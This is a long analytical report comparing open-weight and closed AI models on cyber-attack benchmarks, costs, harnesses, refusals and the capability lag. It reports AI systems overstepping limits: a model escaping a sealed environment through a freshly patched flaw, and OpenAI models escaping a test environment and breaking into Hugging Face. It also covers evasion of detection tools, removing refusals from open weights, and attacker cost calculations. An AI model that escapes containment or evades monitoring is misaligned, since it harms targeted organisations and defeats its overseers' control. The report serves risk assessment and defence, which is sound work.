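AgentCyberRange, the test by Liu and colleagues that showed agents wasting steps on dead-end machines, is broader than Vals's test. It includes 15 real web applications with 110 flaws, and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total. The networks average about 20 machines each, the same size as The Last Ones. Liu and colleagues gave all six agents matched instructions and budgets, so comparing them is fairer than comparing results from different testers.

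GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, did best at both stages of the attack. Inside the networks, it completed about 2.6 times as many tasks as the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on an average attempt. The ratio falls to about 2.3 when counting tasks completed at least once in three attempts, so someone who can make several attempts loses slightly less by using the open-weight model.

In a single attempt, GPT-5.5 typically failed more than a quarter of the tasks that it completed at least once in three attempts. One run is a poor guide to what an agent can do on such a network, and a difference of a few points between two models may disappear when testers run them again.

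GPT-5.5 completed 16.1% of the web-exploitation tasks, about half its rate inside the networks. Tests that start with the intruder already inside, as The Last Ones does, may therefore skip a difficult part of the attack. But an intruder doesn't need to exploit every flaw, and the 15 applications had about seven each. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 16% chance of exploiting each flaw, it would exploit at least one in about 70% of the applications. The true figure is probably lower, since an agent that misunderstands an application tends to miss several of its flaws, and some flaws don't lead into the network.

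These results also come from an earlier generation of models, and AgentCyberRange has no results for GLM-5.3 or the two Astra models. It does compare an open-weight model with a closed model released in the same month, and the closed model performed much better.

### A ranking that a better harness overturned

Booz Allen, an American government contractor, has published an index that ranks 18 models by how dangerous they are as attackers. The company sells cybersecurity services and stands to gain if its customers fear AI attackers, so the index deserves more caution than AISI's results.

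The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes tests in which Anthropic's Mythos came first by a wide margin. In the harder test, Mythos was the only model to succeed. It started outside the network with no credentials, broke in, and took control of the domain, which gives an intruder authority over the company's Windows machines and accounts.

| Model | Kind | Booz Allen index |
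|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Closed | 80 (implied) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 13 |

This ranking resembles the others at the top but differs in the middle. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, although CAISI found Opus 4.8 clearly ahead on both exploit writing and hacking puzzles. Kimi K3 scored only one point higher than GLM-5.2, although it got noticeably further than GLM-5.2 in both AISI's and Irregular's tests. If Booz Allen left the closed models' safeguards on, refusals could have lowered some of their scores.

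Sonnet 5 ranked 15th in Booz Allen's results, with 13 points. When Booz Allen paired it with a harness that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, it scored 80 and rivalled Mythos. That gain is larger than the gap between Mythos and either open-weight model.

A harness that helps one poorly performing model so much could presumably help an open-weight model too. It would supply some of what Irregular found GLM-5.2 lacked, such as a reliable record of progress and a reason to return to the main objective.

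The effect may not be as large elsewhere. Sonnet 5 may have scored 13 because something in the original set-up did not suit it, in which case the harness removed an artificial handicap. Following a standard procedure, which software can enforce, may also matter more in Booz Allen's tests than working out something new. On Zero Energy, the agents had to design experiments and build their own tools, and a harness can't easily do that for them. Still, one effect this large is enough to show that a bare model's rank can badly understate what an attacker could do with it.

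### What counts as a defended network

Some of these tests include defences, but none of those defences has as many options as a security team. In A Security's test of web applications behind firewalls, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with under 2.5% for the other models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Straying like this does an intruder little harm when the only obstacle is a firewall, but it could help defenders notice the intruder if they are watching, because the agent touches more systems than it needs to.

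Irregular's suite includes monitoring tools that react automatically to the intruder, which is closer to a real defence. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have completed attacks in this suite, but its scenarios are private, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly the tools reacted to these attacks, or whether the tools detected them and failed to stop them.

The evasion scores are the best evidence about stealth, and they are discouraging for an attacker. They stayed between 51% and 56% for all three OpenAI models, while the success rate on whole scenarios more than doubled from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. It averaged 100% in the other two areas, so the two tasks it never solved were both evasion tasks.

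Astra improved a lot on Irregular's scenarios without getting better at stealth, so those scenarios probably don't require much of it, and progress on simulated networks may overstate progress against a company with a competent security team. An intruder with a 52% chance of getting past each of three independent detection tools would evade all three only 14% of the time.

Irregular has not reported comparable evasion scores for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. If open-weight models are about as good at evasion as closed ones, the gap between them could be smaller on a well-monitored network than on an unmonitored one, because detection would stop many of the closed models' attacks too. Or it could be larger, because a less reliable agent makes more failed attempts that might give it away.

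Zero Energy had no one to respond to an attack, so detection made no difference there. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would have about a 45% chance of finishing before it was shut out. One lasting 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would have about an 11% chance. Two models with the same perfect score on an undefended network could therefore perform very differently on a defended one because one is faster.

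Speed also matters for defences that rely on installing updates. In one FrontierCyber run, Irregular asked GPT-5.6 Sol to escape from a sealed environment for running code. The environment's developers had added a fix for a flaw to their public source code 55 minutes before the run began. The model found the change, suspected that the installed version still had the flaw, and completed the task about five hours after the fix appeared. Users got the fix in a new release four days later, so even a company that installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed for most of that time.

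Peter Haigh of the NCSC does not think the Zero Energy results show that a model could evade a capable security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems. But according to Help Net Security, he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. Both can be true because many companies have no such team.

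None of these tests put an open-weight model against a security team, human or AI, that investigates alarms and locks the intruder out. The existing tests are therefore far more relevant to attacks by criminals looking for unguarded networks than to attacks by a state on a well-guarded one.

### Where the tests agree

| Test | Network | Defences | What the testers counted | Open-weight result | Leading closed result |
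|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | One network, largely fixed route | None | Completed runs | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Two US models: 13 of 20 |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 to 13 private scenarios, several possible routes | Monitoring tools that react | Scenarios completed at least once | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | Gemini 4 Argon: 12 of 12 |
| Vals | Two company networks | Not described | Objectives | DeepSeek: 73% | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% |
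| AgentCyberRange | Eight networks, 156 machines | Decoys | Tasks completed per attempt | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 12.2% | GPT-5.5: 31.7% |
| Booz Allen | Windows networks | Not described | Index points | Kimi K3: 38 | Mythos: 80 (implied) |
| Zero Energy | One hardened network, no planted route | Automated, with nobody responding | Completed runs | None published | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

The tests agree most closely on how the models rank. AISI, Irregular and Booz Allen all found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, though only slightly in Booz Allen's test, and that the best closed models did much better than both. GLM-5.2 also stalled in Irregular's scenarios, so its stall near step 11 of The Last Ones was probably not specific to that network.

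The size of the gap varies across the five tests. The open-weight result is 15% of the leading closed result on The Last Ones, 23% on CyScenarioBench, 38% on AgentCyberRange, 48% on Booz Allen's index and 90% on the Vals test. The two lowest shares come from the two tests that count whole attacks, while the other three give partial credit, so scoring explains much of the variation.

Partial credit doesn't explain why DeepSeek did so much better on the Vals test than on AgentCyberRange, since both tests count parts of an attack. Vals ran its test months later and may have used a newer DeepSeek model. Its networks may also have been easier, and when every model completes most of the objectives, there is little room for a large gap between them.

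Both kinds of test can also be too easy to separate the strongest models. Gemini 4 Argon has completed every scenario that Irregular gave it, so, as with The Last Ones, an open-weight model could match it on CyScenarioBench and still be well behind on harder tasks.

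## Price, hardware and safeguards in practice

An attacker cannot always use the model with the best test score, because its developer may refuse access or it may cost too much to run hundreds of times. A weaker model may be more useful if it is cheap and no one monitors its use.

### What a run costs

AISI estimated what a full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones costs at the prices developers advertise.

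| Model | Kind | Price of one run | Runs for $850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $46 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | $1.19 | 714 |

These prices depend heavily on how the seller charges for the text that a harness resends at every turn. Many sellers give a large discount on text their servers have just processed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists Z.ai's prices for GLM-5.3 as $0.26 per million tokens of repeated input, $1.40 for new input and $4.40 for output. At those prices, a 100-million-token run with 90 million repeated tokens, 8 million new ones and 2 million of output would cost about $43, or $146 without the discount. AISI warns that real costs may differ from its estimates because it used outside hosts for the open-weight models.

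According to Mediafax, an attempt in the Vals test cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's restricted model. The two models' overall scores differed by only eight percentage points.

The price of a full run is a poor guide to cost if one model needs far fewer tokens than another to do the same job. AISI therefore also compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

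### Cost per success

An attacker also pays for the attempts that fail. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, the attacker needs 1/s attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is c/s.

Suppose a closed model costs $85 per run and completes 60% of attacks (the success rates here are invented). Each completed attack then costs $142 on average. An open-weight model that costs $46 per run but completes only 10% of attacks would cost $460 per completed attack, over three times as much. One that costs $1.19 per run and completes 2% would cost only $60. In general, a model at half its rival's price costs less per completed attack if it succeeds more than half as often, and the same rule holds for any other fraction. At AISI's prices, GLM-5.2 costs less per completed attack than Opus if its success rate is more than 54% of Opus's. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the threshold is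 only 1.4%.

Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, gives a real example of the cost of failure. GPT-5.2 built a difficult exploit in a run that used 50 million tokens and cost about $50, but Heelan was running four agents at once, which brought the total cost to about $150.

None of the models in AISI's price comparison completed The Last Ones, so nobody can calculate their cost per completion. Ten failed runs don't rule out a low completion rate, and a very cheap model could succeed rarely and still have a low cost per completion. At $1.19 a run, DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $119 per completion on average if its true completion rate were 1%, and ten runs would still produce no completions about 90% of the time. Its low average number of steps makes even 1% doubtful, but only many more runs could rule that rate out, and they would not cost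 much.

A low price per token does not guarantee a low cost per success. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models three attempts at each of the 39 hacking puzzles in the Cybench test, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt for most models. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 86.4% of its attempts and the closed GPT-5.5 in 94.1%. DeepSeek made an average of 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. Dividing total spending by successful attempts gives a cost per success of $0.48 for DeepSeek, $0.39 for GPT-5.5 and $1.06 for Opus 4.8, another closed model. The published figures are three times as high because they divide the cost of all three attempts by the number of puzzles.

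### Failures that repetition cannot fix

The formula c/s assumes that each attempt has the same, independent chance of success. An attacker with $119 could run a $1.19 model 100 times. If each run has a 2% chance of completion, the attacker has an 87% chance of at least one completion. But if the model always stalls at the same step, all 100 runs will fail, and buying more won't help.

Most real cases probably lie in between, since agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. The attacker still learns something from the failures. If ten cheap runs all end at the same step, it makes sense to try another network, another model or a human expert instead of an eleventh run.

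GLM-5.2's stall near step 11 of The Last Ones looks like a failure of this kind, but that figure is an average, and individual runs may have stopped at different steps. AISI could settle this by publishing the step at which each run ended. That data would be better evidence of how much cheap repeated runs help than the price is.

Using a second model may help if the two get stuck in different places. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested this on ten scenarios in which a model had to find and exploit a vulnerability. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, but approached the scenarios differently. Lebovic took the better of the two results on each scenario, and the combined score matched Claude Opus 4.7's.

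In this comparison, the open-weight pair got two attempts at each scenario and Opus 4.7 got only one. Lebovic considers that fair because a full iteration cost $3.57 with DeepSeek and $129.24 with Opus 4.7, and money limits real users more often than tokens do. This is a reasonable way to compare what an attacker can buy, but it leaves unclear how much of the gain came from combining different models, because two attempts by GLM-5.1 alone might also have beaten one by Opus 4.7. The two models also worked separately, so the result does not show that one could continue a long attack after the other had stalled.

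### Larger budgets

Attackers can also give each attempt more tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments by AISI and Irregular on models released up to November 2025. Older models tended to get stuck early, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Newer models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

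In these experiments, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. As the budget grows, cost per success therefore falls at first, because a very small budget produces hardly any successes, but eventually rises. By then, most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a mistake it can't recover from or is pursuing an approach that can't work.

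In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its whole budget, the success rate would rise sixfold and the cost 25-fold, so each success would cost about four times as much. The attacker could instead spend the 50 million tokens on 25 short attempts, which would have a 72% chance of at least one success if failures were independent. One long run is better when the short attempts would all fail for the same reason, or when the task needs more than 2 million tokens. Long attacks often need more, because the agent has to explore a whole network before it can finish.

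The firm Lyptus Research found that token budget had a large effect on time horizons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 cyber tasks and involved ten professional security experts. With a budget of 2 million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With 10 million tokens, this time horizon rose to 10.5 hours.

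Part of that increase may come from retrying. According to AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so the reruns could only raise its score. If the chance of failure per minute of human work is constant, as Ord assumed, and attempts are independent, one retry with the original budget would raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 5.5. The larger budget probably accounts for much of the remaining increase, but the 10.5-hour figure does not isolate the effect of using five times as many tokens.

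Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security-testing company XBOW, thinks that cheaper models can now overtake expensive ones if given extra time. He told CyberScoop, in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, that this did not work six months earlier because an open-source model on a long, complex task "would just get lost". The cheaper models he refers to include GLM-5.2 but also closed models such as Opus 4.7. If he is right, a small improvement in a model's ability to stay on task could have a large effect, because it would make running cheaper models for longer worth paying for.

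The evidence from Cybench partly supports him. With the same $2.10 limit, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded more often than Opus 4.8, which managed 76.2%. But when Kassianik and colleagues recalculated the scores as if each attempt had stopped at $0.80, they found that the rest of the budget added more for Opus 4.8 (18.8 percentage points) than for DeepSeek (10.3). On another test, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) found that the expensive Opus 4.5 did poorly under low spending limits but could achieve the best results with enough money. Which model works best for an attacker may therefore depend on their budget.

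### Better harnesses

A better harness can raise the success rate and lower the price of each attempt. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) added strategic guidance, based on game theory, to an agent running a specialised security model. The success rate on practice targets rose from 13.3% to 42.9%, and the cost per success fell from $2.71 to $0.12. Successes became only about three times as frequent, so most of the saving must have come from each attempt becoming about seven times cheaper, perhaps because the agent wasted less effort on poor leads. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the percentages could come from as few as 15 runs without the guidance and seven with it.

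Agents can also share what they learn. CyberScoop reports an Anthropic experiment in which agents searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents working separately found 21, while a coordinated group found 266. The group used about four times as many tokens in total, but about two thirds fewer per vulnerability. Anthropic used its own closed models, but this way of organising agents does not require a closed model.

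Models are also hard to compare by name because test results depend on the harness. In a test by the software company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness solved 35, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Both the model and the harness differed, so the seven-task lead can't be attributed to the model alone. AISI acknowledges that its simple harness and token cap understate what models can do.

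### Hosting the largest models

Downloading the weights is free, but running them takes expensive hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about as many as GLM-5.2, which CAISI ran in a compressed form that takes one byte per parameter. In that form, the weights occupy about 750 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the graphics cards CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need six cards. The model also needs memory for its context, so a server with eight cards is a natural choice. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1.56-terabyte file would not fit on eight H200s and needs newer cards with more memory.

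GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token. This makes it faster and cheaper to run, but the server still has to hold all 753 billion because the next token may use different ones.

Few criminals would need to buy a server, since they could rent one, as CAISI did. Renting makes most sense for somebody who wants to run many attacks at once, because one server can handle several runs at the same time. At the 90 tokens per second reported for GLM-5.3, writing the 2 million tokens of output in the earlier example would take about six hours. At a hypothetical rent of $30 per hour, the server would cost about $185, compared with about $43 for the same run at Z.ai's prices. With five or more runs at once, the server would be cheaper.

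A third-party host almost entirely removes the hardware problem, because the customer needs only an account and a way to pay. AISI and Kassianik et al. both accessed open-weight models this way. The host can see what its customers send and ban them, so an attacker loses much of the privacy that makes open weights attractive. But a customer banned by one host can still use the model through another host or on a rented server, whereas a ban by the developer of a closed model cuts off access to it.

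Cost may still discourage some attackers from using the largest models. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3 and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. TeamT5 was probably referring to private hosting. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 cost $0.84 per task and GLM-5.2 $0.44 on a set of general tasks, a difference unlikely to deter attackers willing to use a third-party host.

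Smaller models also reduce the hardware an attacker needs. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, so with the same compression its weights would fit on three H200s. Anthropic's researchers used it to build a browser exploit for about $20, so an attacker with expert help may not need the largest model.

### What the models refuse

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, did not change the refusal rate much, and the answers they produced often contained less useful detail. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI gave it from ExploitBench.

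These results are compatible, because the tasks did not state a harmful purpose and building an exploit involves the same work for a criminal as for a researcher. A model that refused all such work would be useless to many defenders. Still, doing it whenever no harmful purpose is stated is a serious weakness in a long attack, which consists mostly of technical steps that look innocent or ambiguous on their own. GLM-5.3 has the same weakness. The Straits Times reports that it refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Anthropic found that it refused plainly malicious requests but was otherwise fairly easy to misuse.

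Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals, so these tests only show how the models behave before somebody modifies them.

Closed models have additional safeguards outside the model, but AISI and CAISI switched these off for their capability tests. OpenAI confirms this for AISI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores therefore overstate what an outsider can get from these models.

Kassianik and colleagues used ordinary accounts, so their Cybench results are closer to an outsider's experience. All the attempts in this table had a limit of $2.10.

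| Model | Kind | Attempts refused, of 117 | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 7 | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 0 | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 10 | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 5 | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 39 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 106 | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 117 | 0% |

Sol solved all 11 attempts it did not refuse, so its low score reflects its safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Because its refusals cost almost nothing, it also has the lowest cost per success in the table, about $0.14. An attacker would gain little from this low cost, because if Sol refuses a request for its content, it will probably refuse the same request again.

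After the account passed the first level of OpenAI's identity verification, Sol solved 87.2% of attempts. Kassianik and colleagues caution that the two tests took place on different dates and that OpenAI's systems may have changed between them. Luna's score fell by seven points over the same period. But such a large change in a model that had refused nine attempts in ten suggests that verification accounted for much of the increase. If so, the strength of the safeguard depends on how well OpenAI checks identities.

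For an unverified outsider, the best open-weight models were much more useful than Sol or Fable 5. Kimi K3 succeeded in 86.3% of attempts and GLM-5.2 in 73.5%. But Luna, a smaller closed model from the same family as Sol, refused far less often than Sol and did better than GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5, an older closed model on sale to the public, rarely refused and did better than all of these models. Filters may flag short puzzles less often than an attack on a company network, so GPT-5.5 might refuse more often in a real intrusion.

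Closed models therefore also give outsiders considerable help, and criminals have misused them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without security expertise can now solve hard hacking exercises with Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available agent. In RAND's earlier trials, both novices and technical users found those exercises very difficult, even with eight hours and help from leading chatbots from August 2025.

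### Restricted access and the delay of GLM-5.3

Developers don't release their strongest cyber models to the general public. Besides Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, Google has given a cyber model to a small group of testing partners, according to Conger's *Autonomous Threat*. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026, the Trump administration limited access to Anthropic's Mythos and to Fable 5, the general-use version that Anthropic had modified to be worse at hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*.

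Some evidence suggests that restricted access helps the selected defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American firms in April. A paper compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join, according to a social media post reproduced by Mediafax. The 13 disclosed about 36 more vulnerabilities per firm each month, on a base of 29. The gain shrank to about 40% against 26 large firms from outside China, which are probably a better match. Anthropic also chose the participants, and firms already planning to look harder for flaws may have been more likely to join.

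Restrictions on closed models do less good once an open-weight model offers similar help. Lawfare argues that freely available models are already extremely useful for organising many offensive tasks, and The Geek draws a similar conclusion from the Vals results. This is a fair objection to restrictions for tasks on which open-weight models have caught up. But restricted models still appear to be well ahead on the hardest simulated networks, so restricting them still denies attackers capabilities that they cannot get from a downloadable model.

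Z.ai temporarily restricted access to GLM-5.3. When it announced the model in August, it said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks (the wait may have been three) to test and strengthen the safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios. Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws. It acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

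A delay like this gives software makers time to fix the flaws that Z.ai and its partners have already found. It doesn't help with flaws that other users find later, and two weeks is too short for many organisations to install the fixes. Stronger refusals also offer little lasting protection, because users can modify the model. The delay was useful, but much weaker than the access controls on closed models, which developers can keep in place for as long as they want.

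OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the announcement by warning that open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the warning is consistent with AISI's concern that defenders could lose the time they have to prepare.

### Open weights for defenders

The safeguards of closed models can also block defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing site. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to investigate, which meant showing the model real attack tools and techniques. The commercial models they would normally have used refused to help, so they ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's AI agent went 'rogue' and hacked another company*.

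Running the model privately also kept the attacker's data, and any credentials in it, inside the company. A programme for verified defenders could have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had joined it before the attack. But with a closed model, the evidence would still have gone to an outside provider, and in this case OpenAI's models had carried out the break-in.

Refusals may be less common in ordinary investigations. Kassianik and colleagues also had models search security logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Fable 5 refused in five of 93 attempts, and the GPT-5.6 models never refused. Hugging Face's case was probably harder because it involved live attack material from a new incident.

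The same test suggests that cheap models help investigators less than they help attackers. Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, Kimi K3 87.1% and GLM-5.2 68.2%. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, whereas extra money had clearly helped it with the hacking puzzles. Kassianik and colleagues explain that the additional spending often paid for more searches after the agent had already missed the important clue. The exact scores may be unreliable because the questions are old and public, and Opus 4.8 could earn half of the points without seeing any logs.

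Cheap repetition is just as useful to defenders, who need to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month HackerOne contest to find flaws in the live networks of organisations such as banks, airlines and government agencies. Rayan Krishnan, the chief executive of Vals, also sees DeepSeek's low price as an advantage for companies that want to test their own networks. A company that spends $3 on such a test still has to repair the flaws the model finds, and a cheaper model does not lower the cost of those repairs.

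## Measuring the lag in months, and what would show it closing

Testers usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that scores about the same as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks, which gives a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which gives a lag of just under seven months. AISI's range of four to seven months therefore comes from testing the same open-weight model on short tasks and on long attacks, and the lag was longer on long attacks.

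DeepSeek V4-Pro only partly fits that range. It matched a closed model five months older on short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been a leader at cyber tasks, so V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on that attack.

AISI's figure of six to ten months for most of 2025 is harder to check because it comes from internal tests. Public results from CAISI are compatible with it. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, on CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit known flaws in web applications. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, while Anthropic's Opus 4, more than five months older, scored 66.7%. But a single test can mislead, as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was far behind Opus 4 on CVE-Bench (42.2% against 66.7%) and slightly ahead of it on the hacking puzzles of Cybench (49.5% against 46.9%).

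### CAISI's single scale

To avoid depending on any one test, CAISI pools many of them using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same table of answers. In the version that CAISI uses, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

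p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI chooses the values of each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) that best fit the actual results. A model solves a task half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty. The odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are e^(θ − δ), so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

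A 400-point gain on CAISI's charts multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. That would raise a 50% success rate to 91%, and a 10% success rate to 53%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of success, but that is roughly true only for tasks the model almost never solves.

CAISI's method pools the benchmarks and allows only one ability per model, so the fitted gap between two models is a compromise across benchmarks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the capabilities and Mythos Preview reached 57.2%. If all the capabilities were equally difficult, the gap would be about 276 points. The same calculation for the puzzles in CTF-Archive gives 188 points.

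Giving each model a single ability score is a serious limitation for long attacks, because two models with the same score should then do equally well at everything. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 have similar scores on CAISI's cyber scale, yet GLM-5.2 stalled earlier on The Last Ones. The cyber scale in CAISI's July report also used no simulated networks, only ExploitBench, CTF-Archive, Cybench and CVE-Bench. It therefore measures hacking skill but is weak evidence of how well a model can sustain a long attack.

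CAISI then plots ability against release date and fits one straight line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones, starting with OpenAI's o1. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months. This has worked for comparing closed and open-weight models because the leading Chinese models have had open weights. It will work less well if more Chinese developers keep their best models closed, as Alibaba has.

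### Why the estimates differ

| Source of estimate | Open-weight model | What the testers compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tests | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models as a group | Time horizon on cyber tasks | About 5.7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 |
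| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Pooled cyber tests | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Pooled tests in all subjects | 6 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they measure different abilities. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it six months behind. On cyber tasks, it was four months behind. The general lag is therefore a poor estimate of the cyber lag.

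The last two rows are harder to reconcile because both cover the same model and subject. The Straits Times reports CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 is around four months behind, while Barry puts it six to seven months behind. Four months before Z.ai's mid-August announcement was mid-April, just after Mythos Preview came out. Six to seven months before the announcement was January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6. The disagreement is therefore about whether GLM-5.3 is closer to Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6.

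The jump between them was unusually large. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) calculates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend among earlier models. When an open-weight model scores in the middle of such a jump, no closed model has a similar score to compare it with, so a small difference in its score or in the choice of tests can move the estimated lag by two months or more.

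GLM-5.3's reported results are close to Mythos Preview's on one benchmark but well below them on another. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 reached 54.4% of the capabilities on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, while CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is only a little more than half of Mythos Preview's published score.

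The choice of tests probably affects the measured lag too. In June, Epoch AI's index combined about fifteen sets of tests, including three of long attacks: AISI's ranges, Irregular's scenarios and OpenAI's internal ranges. If open-weight models are weaker at long attacks, including these tests should lengthen the measured lag, provided the index has scores for both kinds of model. But Epoch AI took its scores from many testers who used different settings, so its index is less uniform than CAISI's.

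Some tests can no longer measure a lag. The leading models score nearly the same on CyberGym, where Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 is slightly ahead of Anthropic's later model Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

### Crossing dates

Another way to measure the lag is to pick a threshold and compare when the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossed it. The table uses the models' release dates because testers often run a test weeks or months later.

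| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CyScenarioBench scenario completed | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 7 months |
| The Last Ones completed once | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Complete V8 exploits on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August or September 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
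| The Last Ones completed in at least half of runs | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None (Kimi K3: 1 of 10) | More than 3 months |
| 29% average success on CyScenarioBench | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None (GLM-5.3: at most 23%) | More than 4 months |
| Cooling Tower completed once | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None reported | More than 2 months |
| Zero Energy completed once | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No published test | Unknown |

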